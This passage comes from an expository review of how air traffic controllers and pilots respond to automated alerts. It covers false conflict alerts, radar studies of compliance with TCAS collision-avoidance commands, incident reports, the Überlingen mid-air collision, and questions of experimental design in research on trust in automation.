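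*Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* used radar tracks to classify 497 alerts from five facilities as true or false, and found that 47% were false. Controllers at facilities with more false alerts were no more likely to miss true ones or respond to them late, so there was no sign of a cry-wolf effect. But the study compared only five facilities and could have missed a moderate effect. Controllers also had good reason to keep paying attention, because about half the alerts were true.

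Allendoerfer and colleagues still recommend making it a top priority to reduce nuisance alerts, because these alerts interrupt controllers, which is a problem even if controllers respond well, and could make them less responsive. The researchers also recommend alerts with several levels of urgency, but graded alerts brought no general benefit in Wickens and Colcombe's experiments with student pilots.

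### Pilots and collision-avoidance commands

A conflict alert leaves the controller to decide what to do, whereas the collision-avoidance system TCAS gives the pilot a command. Michalski and Drozdowski (2022) examined how often pilots obey these commands in *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection*, a study for EUROCONTROL, the European air navigation agency. They analysed a year of radar data covering more than nine million flight hours in the busy airspace of western and central Europe. The data contained 1,176 first commands that lasted at least eight seconds, and the researchers could assess 1,032 of them.

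The compliance rate depends heavily on the definition of compliance. Under Method A, which follows industry guidance, an aircraft must have reached roughly the commanded rate of climb or descent after eight seconds. Method B allows the pilot five seconds to react and then expects a normal acceleration. Suppose an aircraft is descending at 1,000 feet a minute when TCAS commands a climb of 1,500 feet a minute. A pilot who responds exactly as TCAS's designers assumed will be climbing at only about 450 feet a minute after eight seconds, which fails Method A but passes Method B.

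Pilots followed 38% of commands by Method A and 55% by Method B. The gap is even larger for responses in the wrong direction, at 34% and 1%. Most of these responses were to commands to level off. Aircraft were climbing or descending at more than 2,100 feet a minute on average when they received such commands, and even after eight seconds of a textbook response they would still be climbing or descending at about 650 feet a minute. Michalski and Drozdowski think this causes Method A to overcount responses in the wrong direction. After 12 seconds, the two methods give almost the same compliance rate, at 55% and 54%.

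The table uses Method B and separates the two main kinds of command.

| Response after eight seconds | Climb or descend (270 commands) | Level off (759 commands) |
|---|---|---|
| Followed | 31% | 63% |
| Right direction, but too weak | 39% | 28% |
| No measurable response | 23% | 4% |
| Opposite direction | 3% | Under 1% |
| Stronger than required | 3% | 5% |

TCAS typically commands an aircraft to level off when it is fast approaching its assigned altitude and another aircraft is flying 1,000 feet beyond that altitude. The pilot was going to level off anyway, so compliance is weak evidence that the command influenced the pilot. A command to climb or descend more often conflicts with the crew's plan. Of the 38 crews who received one in level flight, 24 (63%) made no measurable response, compared with 17% of crews who were already climbing or descending.

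By Method A, pilots followed only 18% of climb commands below about 10,000 feet and 21% above about 18,000 feet. Seeing the other aircraft therefore can't be the whole explanation for why pilots disobey, although safety experts have often assumed that they do so mostly at low altitude, where they can see it.

Not following commands probably reduced safety in the closest encounters. Among aircraft that passed within one nautical mile horizontally and 1,000 feet vertically, those whose pilots followed a climb or descend command passed about 460 feet above or below the other aircraft on average, compared with about 280 feet for those whose pilots did not respond. Only seven of these aircraft had pilots who followed a command, and their encounters may have been easier.

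Pilots can also switch off the commands and keep only the traffic alerts. Over two weeks, crews on 696 of 122,068 airline flights (0.6%) flew this way for at least five minutes above 10,000 feet. The count excludes lower altitudes because pilots sometimes choose this mode deliberately on parallel approaches, to avoid commands about an aircraft they can see. Michalski and Drozdowski believe that most of the 696 crews selected the mode by mistake, although some aircraft probably had faulty equipment. Crews may not notice the error because the display still shows traffic.

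There seems to be no newer measurement on this scale. The aviation safety site SKYbrary repeated the same rates in March 2025, in *Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RA Using Radar Data*. The airline association IATA planned to add Method B to its data service for airlines in 2025, which would let them monitor their own crews.

### When continuing to land counts as obedience

Londner and Moss (2018), in *Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to Collision Avoidance System Resolution Advisories*, studied a much larger set of 80,955 encounters that US radars recorded between 2008 and 2016. They included only encounters in which the first command was to climb or descend. They defined compliance more loosely than EUROCONTROL did. They counted a pilot as complying if the aircraft was moving in the commanded direction at 400 feet a minute or more at some point in the next 15 seconds, even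 though the command was for 1,500 feet a minute.

| Situation | Commands followed |
|---|---|
| All encounters | 56% |
| Outside parallel approaches | 62% |
| Parallel approaches | 45% |
| Command reverses the aircraft's climb or descent | 29% |
| Same, on a parallel approach | 7% |

The 45% compliance rate on parallel approaches is lower than the 59% in Pritchett and Hansman's simulator, even though compliance was defined more loosely. But the pilots in service may have been behaving more sensibly. The neighbouring aircraft always strayed toward the pilot in the simulator, whereas TCAS often sounds unnecessarily on parallel approaches in service. Pilots in service can also often see the other aircraft, and they have to abandon the landing if they obey a command to climb.

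Even the 45% probably overstates how much pilots relied on the commands, because pilots who were already descending could be counted as complying with a command to descend even if they ignored it. Among aircraft on parallel approaches that were less than one nautical mile from their neighbour and already descending at 500 to 1,000 feet a minute, Londner and Moss counted more than 99.9% of pilots as complying when TCAS commanded a descent and 4% when it commanded a climb. Nearly all the pilots may simply have carried on landing in both cases. Their overall compliance rate was 39%, and it would have been 36% if they had all ignored the commands and continued their descent.

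Radar records don't show what pilots would have done on their own, as the simulator runs without commands did. A compliance rate therefore can't show how much the commands influenced pilots, or whether a pilot who disobeyed had a good reason. US rules let pilots disregard a command if they have definitely seen the other aircraft and can keep clear of it, or if they believe that obeying would be dangerous. Londner and Moss cite an analysis in which 51% of US commands came when the aircraft were a safe 500 feet apart in altitude.

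Pilots may also disobey commands that they need to follow. Londner and Moss simulated almost four million encounters, many of them dangerous, first assuming that compliance varied with the situation as it did in the radar data, and then that every pilot had the same average chance of complying. The uniform assumption underestimated the risk of a near-collision, which suggests that in dangerous encounters TCAS tends to give the kinds of commands that pilots are less likely to follow.

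Few of the recorded encounters would have ended in a near-collision without TCAS, so the simulation had to assume that pilots respond to a real threat as they do to a similar command in a harmless encounter. This weakens the result, because a pilot who sees another aircraft heading straight at them may be much quicker to obey.

### What pilots report

Pilots sometimes describe what they were thinking, which radar can't record, in confidential reports to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. In 2004, Jacobson and Mosier examined pilots' incident reports for signs of the two strategies that Hammond distinguished, correspondence and coherence. In traffic problems with good visibility, pilots tended to describe reacting intuitively to patterns of cues outside the aircraft. In equipment problems, they more often described comparing instruments and working out a diagnosis.

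This fits Mosier's view that pilots need both strategies. But the type of problem would also shape what pilots write, since a pilot who avoids another aircraft will describe where it was, and one who diagnoses a faulty engine will list the readings. The reports may also make pilots' thinking sound more orderly than it was, because pilots can misremember what they saw, as they did after Mosier and Skitka's simulated engine fire.

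Researchers also cannot use voluntary reports to calculate how common a mistake is. Suppose pilots follow bad automated settings as often as they ignore good alarms, but report one in ten cases of the first mistake and one in a hundred of the second. Over-reliance would then look ten times as common as under-reliance. A bias like this is plausible because a bad setting can take an aircraft off its assigned route, and controllers may notice, while ignoring an alarm usually has no consequences.

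The FAA's Flight Deck Automation Working Group, a joint body of regulators, airlines, manufacturers, pilots and researchers, reviewed 46 accidents and major incidents, 734 voluntary incident reports, and observations from more than 9,000 ordinary flights on which trained observers sat in the cockpit. Its *Report of the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation WG* (2013) contains 29 findings and 18 recommendations.

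The group found that pilots sometimes rely too much on automated systems and may be reluctant to intervene. It also found that crews still confused autopilot modes and made errors when programming flight computers. But it credited automated systems with contributing to aviation's excellent safety record, and found that pilots frequently prevent problems from becoming serious.

Observers on ordinary flights see successes as well as failures, but crews may be more careful when someone is watching. Accident investigators collect far more detail about each case, but only about flights that ended badly. If crews over-rely on automation on 10% of flights, and this triples the risk of an accident, investigators will find over-reliance in 25% of accidents. They can't tell whether 25% is unusually high without knowing how common over-reliance is on safe flights.

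### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Bashkirian Airlines Tupolev Tu-154 and a DHL Boeing 757 collided over Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people aboard. Both aircraft had working TCAS. The 2004 report by Germany's Federal Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Investigation reconstructs the last minute before the collision.

| Seconds before the collision | Tupolev | Boeing |
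|---|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns of traffic | TCAS warns of traffic |
| 43 | Controller tells the crew to descend, and they begin to | |
| 36 | TCAS commands a climb | TCAS commands a descent, and the crew obey |
| 29 | Controller repeats the instruction to descend | |
| 22 | | TCAS commands a faster descent |
| 8 | TCAS commands a faster climb | |

The Tupolev's co-pilot pointed out the TCAS instruction to climb. The captain replied that the controller was guiding them down. Both the Tupolev and the Boeing continued to descend.

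The controller in Zurich was working two stations alone while a colleague rested. Maintenance had disabled the visual conflict alert, and the controller noticed the problem too late to keep the aircraft safely apart. The controller did not know what TCAS advisories either crew had received. In the second instruction, the controller also gave the wrong position for the Boeing, saying it was to the Tupolev's right when it was to the left.

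In hindsight, the Tupolev's crew relied too little on the alarm and too much on the controller. But the investigators looked beyond the crew's judgment and found that international rules and the operators' and manufacturer's instructions for TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. The Tupolev's operations manual described air traffic control and the crew's lookout as the most important protection against collisions, and TCAS as an additional aid. A crew following this order of priority could reasonably have obeyed the controller.

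The two TCAS sets also coordinate their commands, an advantage that the crew could not judge from the alarm's past accuracy. If one crew obeys, the other can cause a collision by disobeying, so the right amount of reliance depends on what the other crew will do as well as on how good the alarm is. Commands were coordinated in this way in 16% of the encounters in EUROCONTROL's data.

A fixed rule solves this problem better than leaving each crew to weigh the two sources in a few seconds. Under the current rule, pilots must follow TCAS instructions immediately, even if they contradict air traffic control (Swiss aviation office, *Resolution advisories*, 2025).

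The accident shows that following a human instruction over an automated one can be disastrous, but not that pilots generally undervalue TCAS. The Strasbourg crew's error was closer to over-reliance, because they left the descent to a wrongly set autopilot. Someone could argue for under-reliance or over-reliance by choosing only one of these accidents. Manoeuvring against a TCAS command usually ends safely. EUROCONTROL's data, counted by Method B, include ten such manoeuvres in a year, and none led to a collision.

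### Sampling situations as they occur

Brunswik's representative design requires experimenters to sample situations as carefully as they sample people. An experiment on pilots should therefore present cases in the same proportions, and with the same relations among cues, as pilots meet at work.

In service, a collision alarm's climb commands on parallel approaches usually go to aircraft that are descending to land, often when there is no real danger. Pilots may have learned to distrust that combination in particular. Experimenters like to vary one thing at a time, so they might instead give descending and climbing aircraft equal numbers of climb and descend commands. An experiment that does this, or in which every alarm is real, can't show whether the pilots' distrust is justified.

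Strictly representative cases would create a different problem, because pilots would hardly ever meet a real threat. If one command in 1,000 were necessary, an experimenter would have to issue about 1,000 commands to see how a pilot responded to a necessary one. Experimenters could instead follow Londner and Moss's simulation, which included many more dangerous encounters than occur in service but weighted each one to reflect how likely it was. However, pilots who met danger unusually often might become more alert.

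Findings about trust can also depend on which people and technologies are studied. In the Brunswik Society's 2016 newsletter, Richard Pak, Ericka Rovira and Anne McLaughlin point out that most research on trust in automation comes from aviation, industry and the military. In a study published that year, they and a fourth researcher compared several consumer technologies and included younger adults, older adults and military personnel. The effect of reliability on trust depended on the technology, the person's age and whether their background was civilian or military. Most models of trust had not predicted this.

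Their summary doesn't give the size of these differences, and they measured trust, which often predicts behaviour poorly. But the result is a good reason not to assume that trust measurements from students using a fictional aid apply to airline captains, or that measurements from captains apply to people using a banking app.

The service records support some of the laboratory findings. Controllers often act before their alerts, which fits Pritchett and Hansman's conclusion that people judge a danger in parallel with the alarm. Pilots resist commands that oppose what they are already doing, as expected if they weigh a command against their own view of the situation. The pilots who "obeyed" by continuing to land confirm that agreement with an aid is a poor measure of reliance.

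The records provide much less evidence about automation bias. If an aid fails to flag a problem and the crew also miss it, there may be no record unless something goes wrong. The records also don't show whether operators adjust when an aid gets better or worse. The comparison of five control centres comes closest to testing this, but the centres differed in more than their false alerts. Radar data can't show whether pilots reject needless commands more often than necessary ones, because once a pilot manoeuvres, nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise.

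Recordings from the aircraft would help with some of this by showing exactly when a command appeared and what the pilot did with the controls. Michalski and Drozdowski note that researchers usually can't obtain them, for logistical, commercial and legal reasons. Airlines already have them for their own flights, and could also ask each crew, soon after a command, whether they had seen the other aircraft and why they responded as they did.
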